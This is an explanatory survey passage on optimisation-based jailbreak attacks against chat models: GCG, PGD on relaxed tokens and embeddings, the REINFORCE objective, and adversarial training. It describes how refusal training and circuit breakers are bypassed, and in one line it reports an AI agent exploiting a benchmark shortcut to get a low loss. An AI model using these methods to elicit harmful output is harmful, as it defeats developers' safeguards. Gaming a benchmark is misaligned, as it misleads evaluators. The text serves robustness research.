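Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, combined the gradient with such a check. They wanted to find out what models such as BERT had already learned, not to attack them, so they searched for extra words that would lead the model to fill in a blank correctly. AutoPrompt uses the gradient to shortlist, say, 10 or 100 tokens for one position at a time, runs the model with each, and keeps the best. With words found this way, RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand.

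*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARCA, which is meant to improve the gradient-based estimate. ARCA puts several random tokens in the position, computes the gradient at each, and averages the results. The average reflects the loss over a wider area than the gradient at one token, so it should give better estimates for replacement tokens whose embeddings are far away. ARCA then runs the model on the top candidates, as AutoPrompt does.

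Jones and colleagues used several optimisers to search for prompts that would make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce a given toxic phrase. For three-token phrases, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%. GBDA, which replaces each choice of token with adjustable probabilities over the vocabulary, succeeded 4% of the time. Jones and colleagues excluded from these rates any phrase that no optimiser elicited in any run, because there may be no prompt that makes GPT-2 produce it.

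PEZ, from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), stays closer to the image method. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes it as a version of projected gradient descent (PGD). Ordinary PGD starts the next step from the projected point, which can leave a search over tokens stuck. Suppose two tokens have one-number embeddings, 0 and 1, and each step moves the prompt up by 0.2. Starting from 0, the search reaches 0.2, the projection returns it to the nearest token at 0, and every later step repeats this.

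PEZ avoids this by keeping a continuous copy of the prompt. At each step, it finds the real tokens nearest to the copy, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the copy. In the example, the copy moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is the one at 1.

Wen and colleagues used PEZ mainly to find short descriptions of pictures. On one collection, an image generator given eight tokens from PEZ produced pictures that scored 0.697 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.707 for a specialised tool that used about 77 tokens. Many descriptions suit a picture, so this search has far more acceptable results than an attack that needs one exact output.

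### Failed attacks on a chat model

By 2023, developers were training chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues examined whether this training withstood attack. In each test, the attacker could add 30 tokens to the user's message, before or after the question, to try to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The chat software then added a marker that the attacker could not change to open the model's turn. This made the task harder than the one ARCA was built for, where the attacker controls the text right up to the output.

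| Model | Trained to refuse | ARCA, tokens before / after question | GBDA, tokens before / after question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 67% / 84% | 12% / 16% |
| LLaMA | No | 2% / 61% | 1% / 10% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 6% / 8% | 0% / 1% |

With the tokens before the question, ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA, which had no refusal training. The rate was probably that low because the attack had difficulty controlling the output from a distance. The same difficulty could explain why Vicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA, looks robust here.

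### Tests with known solutions

To find out whether the attacks were too weak, Carlini and his co-authors ran them on problems that they knew had solutions. They built each problem as follows:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia, for example one that consists of the word "Barack".
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it and record which token GPT-2 produces next. Try every sequence of the chosen length, or a random million if there are too many.
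3. Pick a token that comes next only about once in a million times. After "Barack" the next token is nearly always "Obama", but if the sequence in front ends with an opening bracket, it may be a closing bracket.
4. Give the attack the text and the rare token, and ask it for a sequence that produces the token.

The attack could use 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending on the problem. The team found the problems by brute force, so brute force solves all of them. They also gave the attacks up to ten times as many tokens as each problem required.

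| Tokens the attack could use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the problem called for | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

If one sequence in a million works, a million random guesses will find a working one about 63% of the time. Random guessing would therefore have beaten both attacks at every length, though it might have needed more runs of the model. When random search finds adversarial images that a gradient search has missed, the 2019 checklist treats this as a sign that the gradient attack is faulty.

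In these tests, the attacks usually failed even when a solution certainly existed, so their low success rates on Vicuna are poor evidence of robustness. The tests used only GPT-2 and harmless targets, so they do not prove that adversarial prompts exist for Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues add that GPT-2 is easier to attack, so attacks that fail on it are unlikely to work on a model trained to refuse.

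### The same goal with images

The team then attacked models that accept images as well as text: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. In Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA, one network turns the image into vectors, which the language model processes as if they were token embeddings. The output has a gradient with respect to the pixels, so ordinary PGD works. The attack started from an image of random noise and ran for up to 500 steps to make the reply begin with a chosen toxic phrase.

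The attack succeeded in 100% of cases on every model. The mean l2 distance between the starting and final images was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of Mini GPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. These distances show how little the search had to change the image, but they don't measure robustness within a norm ball, because the attack had no effective limit on ε and the starting image was noise, with no content for a small change to preserve.

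Mini GPT-4 gives the cleanest comparison with the text attacks because it contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged. The toxic phrases and opening conversations also came from the same collections as before. The main difference was that PGD could change the picture's vectors gradually, while the text attacks had to jump between the embeddings of real tokens. Vicuna's refusal training therefore did not protect it against every sequence of input vectors, and the restriction to tokens accounts for much of its apparent robustness.

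That restriction could matter for two reasons. The vectors that make Vicuna misbehave might not correspond to any text, in which case Vicuna would be robust to text attacks. Or texts that work might exist but be hard to find. We can't tell which is true from the image attack, because a picture can produce vectors that no token has. The tests on GPT-2 make the second explanation more likely, and Carlini and colleagues conjecture that a better text attack might make aligned models produce harmful output.

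### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

About a month later, a group that included Carlini published such an attack. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, called it Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The loss is now the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces a chosen target text, so the attack tries to lower it. In the main experiments, it searched over 20 tokens and repeated this loop 500 times:

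1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 positions.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each resulting prompt.
4. Make the one swap that gives the lowest true loss.

The search uses the gradient only to shortlist candidate tokens, then chooses among them by measured loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction of it that takes less compute. The prediction does not have to be exact, because a bad candidate does not affect the choice as long as the sample also contains a good one.

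GCG differs from AutoPrompt in one respect. In each round, AutoPrompt chooses one position and tries swaps only there, while GCG spreads its trials over all 20 positions. If no swap at the chosen position helps much, AutoPrompt makes little progress that round.

Zou and colleagues tested the attacks on 100 harmful strings and counted a success only if the model produced the string exactly. The strings in the full collection of 500 averaged 16 tokens. Each attack could choose 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps.

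| Attack | Exact matches, Vicuna-7B | Exact matches, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% |

AutoPrompt and GCG ran the model the same number of times, so the difference between their results comes from how they used those runs. The comparison with PEZ and GBDA is less even. Each of those ran 16 searches in parallel, for a total of 8,000 gradient steps. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, that is about a tenth of what GCG used. The zeros show that these two methods failed at these settings, but they do not rule out the general approach of changing tokens gradually.

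The gap between AutoPrompt and GCG also depends on the goal. When any attempt to comply with a harmful request counted as a success, AutoPrompt reached 95% on Vicuna and GCG reached 99%. An easy goal therefore hides most of the difference between two optimisers. The difference is larger when the output must match a target string exactly, which a program can check without judging what counts as harmful.

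### The cost of searching over tokens

GCG runs the model 500 × 512 = 256,000 times to choose 20 tokens. A 20-step PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 image needs 20 forward and 20 backward passes to set 3,072 colour values. If each backward pass counts as two forward passes, GCG needs over 4,000 times as many passes, each through a language model with 7 billion weights. Even AutoAttack's Square Attack stops after 5,000 runs of the classifier.

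GCG still covers little of the search space. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about 640,000 ways to change one token in a 20-token prompt, and GCG tries 512 of them at each step.

The results also vary more from run to run. On the images that Mądry and colleagues examined, the result of one PGD run was fairly close to the results of the others. Cardoso and colleagues started several GCG runs from the same prompt and found that the results often differed widely, with a median spread of 20% of the strongest activation the feature reached on ordinary text. Their runs tried only 32 candidates per round, and larger samples might reduce the spread. Still, one failed run on text is much weaker evidence than one failed PGD run on one of those images.

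### Optimisers written by AI agents

Researchers published dozens of variations on GCG in the following years. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with access to the code and results of 33 earlier methods tried to improve on these variations. They wrote new optimisers, tested them, and used the results to write the next ones.

In the benchmark, each attack searches for a 15-token input that makes a language model produce a target of ten random tokens. The target has no meaning, so an optimiser cannot succeed by exploiting what the model tends to write or refuse. Every attack is limited to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. At about two operations per weight per token, this is enough for nearly 290,000 runs of a 7-billion-weight model on 25 tokens, close to the number of runs in the original GCG experiments.

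To make the comparison fair, the researchers also tuned the 25 best earlier methods with a standard program for choosing settings, which made 100 trials per method. These are the losses on new random targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open Chinese model:

| Optimiser | Loss |
|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method, original settings | 4.02 |
| The same method, tuned | 2.45 |
| Best version by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 |
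| Best version by Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 |

The best agent-written optimisers reached a loss of about 0.26, compared with 2.45 for the best tuned method. These losses are logarithmic and correspond to probabilities of about 77% and 9%. The best regular optimiser from GPT-5.5 reached only 2.10, and the best from GLM-5.1 reached 3.64, which is worse than the tuned method.

GPT-5.5 also found a shortcut. The input is longer than the target, so an attack can start with the target already in the input and only has to make the model repeat it. This gave a loss of 0.04. The researchers excluded it from the main comparison because it does not measure how well an optimiser searches, but it shows that inputs with a very low loss existed. This benchmark therefore has known solutions, like the problems that Carlini and colleagues built for GPT-2, and the loss of 2.45 reflects a weak search rather than a robust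 model.

Most of the agents' gains came from combining parts of published attacks and adjusting the settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search got stuck. Claude's best optimiser builds on a method that changes tokens gradually, as GBDA does, so the zeros in the 2023 comparison don't rule out that approach. Claude did much better with the full library of earlier work. Its best loss on the practice targets was 0.12 when it had all 33 methods, compared with 2.12 when it started with only GCG.

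### Robustness figures from older optimisers

Attacks on both text and images give only an upper bound on robustness, but the bounds for text have fallen much further. In the public MNIST challenge, years of work by outsiders lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, replacing AutoPrompt with GCG raised the rate of exact matches to the target strings from 3% to 57% with the same number of trials. Someone who tested that model only with AutoPrompt would have reported that it almost never produced those strings.

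*Claudini* suggests that figures obtained with GCG and its successors may need the same kind of correction. Low success rates are the most doubtful, because a better attack could find more successes, while those already found still count. The size of the corrections is hard to estimate because the benchmark measures loss on random strings, and a tenfold lower loss does not mean ten times as many successful attacks on a real defence.

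An attack's strength depends on its settings and computation as well as its algorithm. Tuning alone cut the loss of the strongest earlier method from 4.02 to 2.45, so a defence tested against an attack at its original settings has not faced that attack at full strength. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports a similar effect in models that rank search results or grade chatbot answers. One of its attacks uses HotFlip's estimates to propose swaps, and tries 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. The paper reports that with smaller budgets, the models can look more robust than they are.

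An attack's success rate on text therefore means little unless the tester also reports the optimiser, its settings and the number of model runs. Carlini and colleagues also proposed that an attack should pass their tests with known solutions before anyone treats its failures as evidence of robustness. Passing would not show that an optimiser is the strongest possible attacker, because people writing prompts by hand have broken defences that automated searches could not.

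## From 2023: projected gradient descent on embeddings and relaxed tokens

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) holds a real prompt at every step, so it has to try out many swaps by running the model. Other researchers let the prompt turn into something nobody could type, so that they could change it gradually, as projected gradient descent (PGD) changes a picture. A language model converts text to numbers in stages, and the search can run at three of them:

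- **Relaxed tokens.** The attack replaces each token's one-hot vector with a list of weights over the whole vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. The attack finally turns the weights back into real tokens.
- **Embeddings.** The attack changes the vectors themselves and usually never returns to text.
- **Internal activations.** The attack changes the numbers that the model's inner layers compute from the embeddings. This also produces no text.

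Changing embeddings predates attacks on chat models. In 2016, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow trained text classifiers on small worst-case changes to word embeddings to improve accuracy on ordinary text. They did not offer the method as a defence, because the changed vectors matched no word, so an attacker could not enter them.

### GBDA's relaxation

GBDA, which Guo and others published in 2021, keeps a score for every token at every position. It adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a number called the temperature, and converts them to positive weights that add up to 1 at each position. The weights are almost even at a high temperature, and lowering it concentrates them until nearly all the weight at each position in a sample falls on one token. Because the weights change smoothly with the scores, the attack can improve the scores by gradient descent.

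Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, point out as a weakness that each sample can look like a single token while the underlying probabilities remain spread out. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, half the samples look like the first and half like the second, and nothing in the method forces the probabilities to settle on one.

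### PGD on relaxed tokens

Geisler and colleagues dropped the random sampling and worked on the weights directly. Each step of their attack goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, which is the same as in GCG, with respect to every weight.
2. Move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Project the weights at each position onto the probability simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1.
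4. Push the weights towards a single token (the entropy projection).
5. Take the token with the largest weight at each position and run the model on that real prompt. Save the prompt if its loss is the lowest so far.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and a gradient step leaves one position with the weights (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), which add up to 1.5. The simplex projection subtracts the same amount from every weight and replaces negative results with zero, so that the weights add up to 1. Here that amount is 0.2, which gives (0.7, 0.3, 0). The third token now has zero weight, and with a vocabulary of tens of thousands, most tokens end up with zero weight this way.

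The entropy projection measures how spread out the weights are with the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of their squares. The index is 0 when all the weight is on one token, and for (0.7, 0.3, 0) it is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42. If the target is 0.2, the projection moves the weights directly away from the even mixture of the tokens with nonzero weight, (0.5, 0.5, 0), until the index reaches 0.2 at about (0.89, 0.11, 0). With more than two such tokens, this can make some weights negative. The attack then repeats the simplex projection and may need several steps to reach the target.

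The published pseudocode appears to reverse this condition. Weights with a Gini index of 0.2 lie about 0.55 from the even mixture. The pseudocode leaves weights alone if they are closer than that and pulls them in to that distance if they are further away. It would therefore leave (0.7, 0.3, 0), which is only 0.28 from the even mixture, unchanged and move the nearly one-hot (0.95, 0.05, 0) back to (0.89, 0.11, 0). *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) repeats the condition but describes the projection as keeping the weights "close" to one-hot, so the inequality is probably a misprint.

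The attack can also change the length of the prompt by giving each position an extra number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the rest of the model attends to it. A position at 0 has no effect. If the search makes no progress for a while, it restarts from the best real prompt found so far.

### Results on Vicuna

Geisler and colleagues compared the three attacks on Vicuna 7B, using 100 harmful requests:

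| Attack | Success after 60 seconds per prompt | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

PGD attacked 25 prompts in parallel, and the table reports the total time divided by 25, so a batch that used the full 60 seconds per prompt ran for 25 minutes. This is a fair way to measure the time needed to test many prompts, but someone with a single prompt would not get an answer in a minute.

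At these speeds, PGD took about 1,700 steps per prompt and GCG about 18, compared with the 500 steps in the original GCG experiments. The four-point difference therefore reflects the attacks' speed and is weak evidence of which is stronger in a long run. GCG's 83% success rate after so few steps also suggests that the measure was lenient. It counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so a harmless or meaningless reply could count. The group had also tuned PGD on Vicuna with 50 of the prompts.

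Most of PGD's advantage over GBDA came from working directly on the weights. Without the entropy projection or variable length, the mean loss was 0.092. Variable length reduced it to 0.085 and the entropy projection to 0.078, but the standard errors were about 0.01, so these gains are uncertain.

### The discretisation gap

A relaxed prompt can have a very low loss while the real prompt made from it has a high one, which weakens the attack. This difference is the discretisation gap. Suppose two tokens have the one-number embeddings 0 and 1, and the loss at embedding x is (x − 0.5)². An even mixture of the two tokens gives x = 0.5 and a loss of 0, but either real token gives 0.25. If the Gini index may not exceed 0.2, the best mixture is about 0.89 to 0.11. Its loss is 0.15, so rounding to a real token raises the loss by 0.10 instead of 0.25. The entropy projection narrows the gap by ruling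 out the mixtures that rounding would change most.

Rounding to real tokens weakens attacks on embeddings more, because nothing keeps their vectors near those tokens. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, tested several methods on 200 harmful requests, with 250 steps each. They counted an attack as successful if one judge model classified the reply as harmful and another scored it above 10, a threshold they chose for considerable harm. With its vectors rounded to the nearest tokens, the embedding attack succeeded on 14% of the requests with Vicuna and 5% with Llama 2.

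The paper's own method adds a penalty for distance from the average embedding of the vocabulary, because most real tokens lie near that average. Its success rate was 48% on Vicuna and 31.5% on Llama 2. In a separate comparison on Vicuna, increasing the penalty's strength from zero to 0.1 raised the success rate from 17.5% to 36%.

Chacko and colleagues also tested PGD on relaxed tokens, and its success rate on Vicuna was 18.5%, compared with 87% in the original paper. There was no public code, so they rebuilt the attack from its published description. They report that their version matched the original results, though the apparent misprint could have affected it. The strict judges and short runs also lowered other methods' success rates, and GCG reached only 21%.

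Converting tokens to text creates a further problem. In the small vocabulary from Steger and colleagues' example, an attack might choose the four tokens "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". They spell "revolution", which the tokeniser turns into a single token, so the model receives a different input from the one the attack optimised. Geisler and colleagues deal with this in the 2025 version of PGD by converting each candidate to text and back before measuring its loss. GCG discards candidates that this conversion changes, unless it changes all of them.

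### The REINFORCE objective

All of these attacks optimize for a fixed target text, typically the opening of a compliant answer. In one example from Geisler and colleagues' 2025 paper, GCG raised the probability of such an opening to over 60% on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, but the attack still failed because the model completed the answer harmlessly. A low success rate can therefore result from a poor target as well as from a robust model or a weak search.

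Their remedy is to maximise the expected harmfulness of the whole response, as scored by a judge model. Generating a response means choosing one token after another, and these choices have no useful gradient. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, gets round this with the identity

∇ₓ E[R(y)] = E[ R(y) ∇ₓ log P(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is a response drawn from the model, and R(y) is the judge's score from 0 to 1. The right-hand side needs only sampled responses, their scores, and the gradients of their probabilities.

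To reduce noise, the attack subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score. If three responses score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their adjusted scores are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45. The attack then changes the prompt to make the first response more likely and the other two less likely. In practice it uses up to four responses: the fixed opening, the model's most likely response, a random one, and the most likely of the harmful responses found so far.

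The new objective worked with both GCG and PGD. These are the success rates on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own judge model:

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
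| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |

With the fixed opening, PGD now had 5,000 steps and GCG its usual 500, and a judge model evaluated the replies. PGD again did about as well as GCG on Vicuna, so the first paper's result did not depend on its lenient measure. PGD succeeded far more often than GCG on Llama 3 and far less often on Llama 2, so neither attack is stronger on every model. A tester who ran only GCG would have found these two models about equally robust (success rates of 35% and 32%), while PGD's success rates on them were 40 points apart.

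The change of objective often mattered more than the choice of optimiser, much as a change of loss accounted for most of Auto-PGD's improvement on images. On Llama 3, GCG with random swaps, using the REINFORCE score to choose among them, clearly beat ordinary GCG with gradient-guided swaps. But in one comparison, a REINFORCE step took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step for GCG, and 33 times as much for PGD.

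GCG used the same judge model to guide the search and to count successes, so some of its successes might come from exploiting the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random sample of replies. PGD used a different judge during the search, which makes its gains somewhat more convincing.

### Embedding attacks without a limit

An attack that stays in embedding space avoids the discretisation gap. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) called such attacks "considerably more powerful" than attacks on tokens. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested them at length in *Soft Prompt Threats*. They added one or more free vectors after a harmful request and adjusted all of them at once, using the sign of the gradient, as the fast gradient sign method does. They set no limit on the size of the vectors, so the method has no projection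 step.

The team counted a request as broken if any response during the search contained no refusal phrase. By that measure, the attack broke 100% of the requests on every model except Vicuna, where a single added vector broke 99.4%. One set of vectors optimised on half of the requests also worked on nearly all of the others.

Under the 2019 checklist for image attacks, an attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should succeed 100% of the time. That success rate shows that the attack works, but it can't be used to distinguish robust models from fragile ones. Schwinn and colleagues therefore also used the attack to test what information a model still contains. One model they tested was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The attack recovered significantly more of the supposedly deleted facts than direct questions did.

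### Training within a small radius

To compare models, or to train them, researchers have to limit the change. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, let the embedding of each token in the prompt move by at most ε in l2 distance. They measured ε in units of the average length of the model's token embeddings and used these values:

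| Model | ε, as a share of the average embedding length |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B | 0.05 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.075 |
| Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini | 0.1 |

These balls are small compared with the distances between embeddings. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart. Even at a cosine of 0.9, the strict minimum that Morris and colleagues set for swapped words, they are 0.45 times that length apart. A ball of radius 0.1 reaches another embedding of the same length only if the cosine is at least 0.995. Unless two tokens have almost identical embeddings, the ball around a prompt contains no other text.

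The attack can still do damage because it moves every token at once. In a prompt of 100 tokens, shifting each embedding by a tenth of an embedding length gives a total l2 distance of one embedding length.

Training follows the min-max pattern that Mądry and colleagues used for images. Ten steps of PGD search for the shift that makes a given harmful answer most likely. The training step then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that shift. One version also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful. An earlier method, R2D2, used GCG for the attack, which took 2,565 forward passes per example. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that R2D2's full training needed 299 times as much computation as theirs.

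Their models became harder to attack with real text. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 40% of requests against the R2D2 version of Zephyr and 10% against theirs. One version of Phi-3-mini withstood GCG, PAIR and a genetic algorithm on every request. But the test had only 40 requests, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. PAIR still succeeded often against some of the other trained models.

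Latent adversarial training moves the attack to the model's internal activations. Casper and others proposed a version for language models earlier in 2024, in which the attack was meant only to disrupt the desired output. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead aimed the attack at a specific harmful answer. PGD changed the activations at four layers, each with its own l2 limit, and only at the positions of the prompt. The team tried a range of limits and chose those that gave the best results, without tying them to the changes that actual text could cause.

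On Llama 3 8B, they compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training under attacks on both embeddings and activations:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| First words of the reply supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
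| Many harmful examples, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement in every row except PAIR, where it raised the attack's success rate. Training under attack lowered every success rate that was still above zero after refusal training. The score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that broke the model.

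### Evidence that the two kinds of robustness go together

A small ball around a prompt's embeddings contains no other text, so robustness inside the ball does not logically imply robustness to any other text. Experiments are needed to show whether it predicts robustness to real prompts.

The training results are one reason to think that it does. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran their procedure on Gemma without the embedding attack, the model gained no robustness to text attacks, so the gain from the full procedure came from the continuous perturbations and not simply from further training. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what that correlation would give with only four models, and all the models were variants of Gemma trained in the same way.

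In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, using six text attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on 33 small open models. They tried 727 altered versions of each of 300 harmful requests on every model, more than 7 million attempts in all, and counted a model as failing on a request if any version worked. They then measured how well three quick tests predicted these failure rates: an embedding attack, supplying the first words of the reply, and making the request unaltered.

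The best linear correlation was 0.87, and by this measure the embedding attack tracked the failure rates more closely than plain requests did. The embedding attack took about five seconds per request, compared with 1,731 seconds for the six text attacks.

An embedding attack gave early evidence of a weakness in the circuit breakers defence that the standard text attack, GCG, did not reveal. The defence trains a model to divert its internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. GCG with a fixed opening succeeded on only 2% of requests against a Llama 3 model with this defence. In 2024, Schwinn and Geisler attacked the defence through the embeddings and questioned its robustness. The 2025 REINFORCE attack then confirmed the weakness with real text, succeeding on 23% of requests. When it started from harmful answers that earlier attacks had drawn from the undefended model, it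 succeeded on 50% of the requests for which those attacks had worked.

### Evidence against

Surprisingly, Beyer and colleagues found that plain requests ranked the models most accurately. Across model families, the rank correlation with the six text attacks was 0.94 for plain requests, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the two other quick tests. Plain requests rarely succeed against a well-trained model, so this test needs a large sample. If a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, a sample of 50 requests will contain no compliance 36% of the time, but this will almost never happen with 300. With fewer than 50 requests, the embedding attack gave the better ranking.

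If simply asking predicts the ranking so well, the embedding attack's high correlation doesn't necessarily mean it measures the same weakness as a text attack. The results of both could reflect how much safety training a model has had. The six attacks are also an imperfect measure, since the REINFORCE attack later found many failures that ordinary GCG had missed.

Results outside chat models are weaker. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' 2017 work on news classifiers, training on continuous changes protected much less against character swaps than training on real swaps did. Tamber and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 in models that score text. They trained each model with a single PGD step on its embeddings, then attacked it with token swaps chosen by HotFlip's estimates. These are the results for a reward model, which grades chatbot answers:

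| Training | HotFlip success rate | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 94 |
| PGD on embeddings | 92.7% | 123 |
| Real token swaps | 68.3% | 258 |

PGD training made the attack slower but hardly less successful, and it gave even less protection against inserted text. When Tamber and colleagues added an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage, an ordinary ranking model raised the passage's score 21.1% of the time. That rate fell to 20.1% after PGD training and to 0.2% after training on inserted sentences. Inserting a sentence adds new words without changing the original ones, unlike PGD, which slightly shifts every existing word. They used only one PGD step in training, and a stronger attack might have transferred better.

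Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their own models and the R2D2 model tended to refuse requests phrased as commands, like those in the training data, and to accept polite ones, whether or not the requests were harmful. Some of the measured robustness was therefore a reaction to grammar, which tests made up of commands would not reveal.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack that has to return to real tokens can succeed on one model and fail on another. The team tried to make process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a written solution, give higher grades to faulty solutions to competition mathematics problems. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a single free vector raised the grade substantially. The team then used relaxed tokens with a growing penalty on spread-out weights, and the resulting 100 real tokens raised the average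 grade from 0.24 to 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the largest rise was from 0.29 to 0.35. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, 100 tokens lowered the grade from 0.66 to 0.44.

Tiwari and colleagues interpret the last result as resistance, which they attribute to the Qwen model's grading rule, under which a solution receives the grade of its worst step. But the attack lowered the grade, so it plainly failed to find good tokens. The cause could be a robust model or a wide discretisation gap, and a test with a known solution, like those Carlini and colleagues built for GPT-2, would help to tell which.

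### Inputs that no user can send

The obvious objection to all tests on embeddings and activations is that they allow attacks outside the real threat model, since someone using a chatbot through a website can send only text. A model that fails when an attacker can choose any vectors might never fail on any text, and a developer who insists on fixing the failure may make the model less useful without preventing any real attack.

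The objection does not apply to attackers who download an open model, because they can feed it any vectors. Schwinn and colleagues found that this took less compute than retraining the model to remove its refusals, and worked at least as well. Models that accept images also accept vectors that match no token, so an attacker can run PGD on the image. In 2023, this made MiniGPT-4 produce toxic phrases.

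For text-only systems, the best defence of these tests is that relaxed-token attacks and unlimited embedding attacks are stricter than text attacks and need far less compute. They allow every real prompt of the same length as inputs, so a proof that no allowed input works would cover all those prompts. No such proof exists for a large language model, and a failed search doesn't show that no input works. Searching a small ball around an embedding also takes little compute, but it isn't a stricter test than a text attack because the ball leaves out nearly all the prompts an attacker could type.

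Small-ball tests are therefore most useful during development. Beyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 with circuit breakers for 1 to 300 steps and found that the results of all three quick tests broadly followed those of the six text attacks. A developer could use such a test to choose which versions to evaluate fully. The choice is less reliable if training used the same embedding attack, because the model may have learned to withstand that attack in particular.

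## From 2023: jailbreaks and the missing reference input

In its original form, GCG can add 20 tokens to a harmful request, while PAIR can rewrite the request completely. Neither rule could be based on how far a prompt can move from an original before the right answer changes, because a jailbreak has no original in the sense that an adversarial image does.

### A rule about outputs

A classifier is robust at a picture x with true class y if it meets this condition:

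f(x′) = y for every x′ within distance ε of x

The label belongs to x, and it carries over to x′ only because the two pictures are close.

Developers who train a chat model to refuse harmful requests want something else. If H is the set of forbidden outputs, the condition is:

f(p) is not in H for any prompt p

A jailbreak has no original input that it must stay close to. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that image researchers needed a norm ball because the right answer depends on the input, whereas a harmful output should never occur. Most jailbreaks start from a harmful request, but the request only sets the goal. A prompt that looks nothing like the request is just as successful if it produces the same instructions.

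This also removes the upper limit that image budgets have. A chat model has to withstand every text, including prompts with 20 or 20,000 added tokens. Testing it on a limited set of prompts is always legitimate, since a failure on any of them breaks the rule, but the rule gives no reason to prefer one limited set to another.

Some researchers think this makes jailbreaks the easier problem. An image classifier must recognise guacamole and never mistake a cat for it, while a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. The answers may each be acceptable but together give the attacker what the model was meant to withhold.

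### Prompt injection and the user's task

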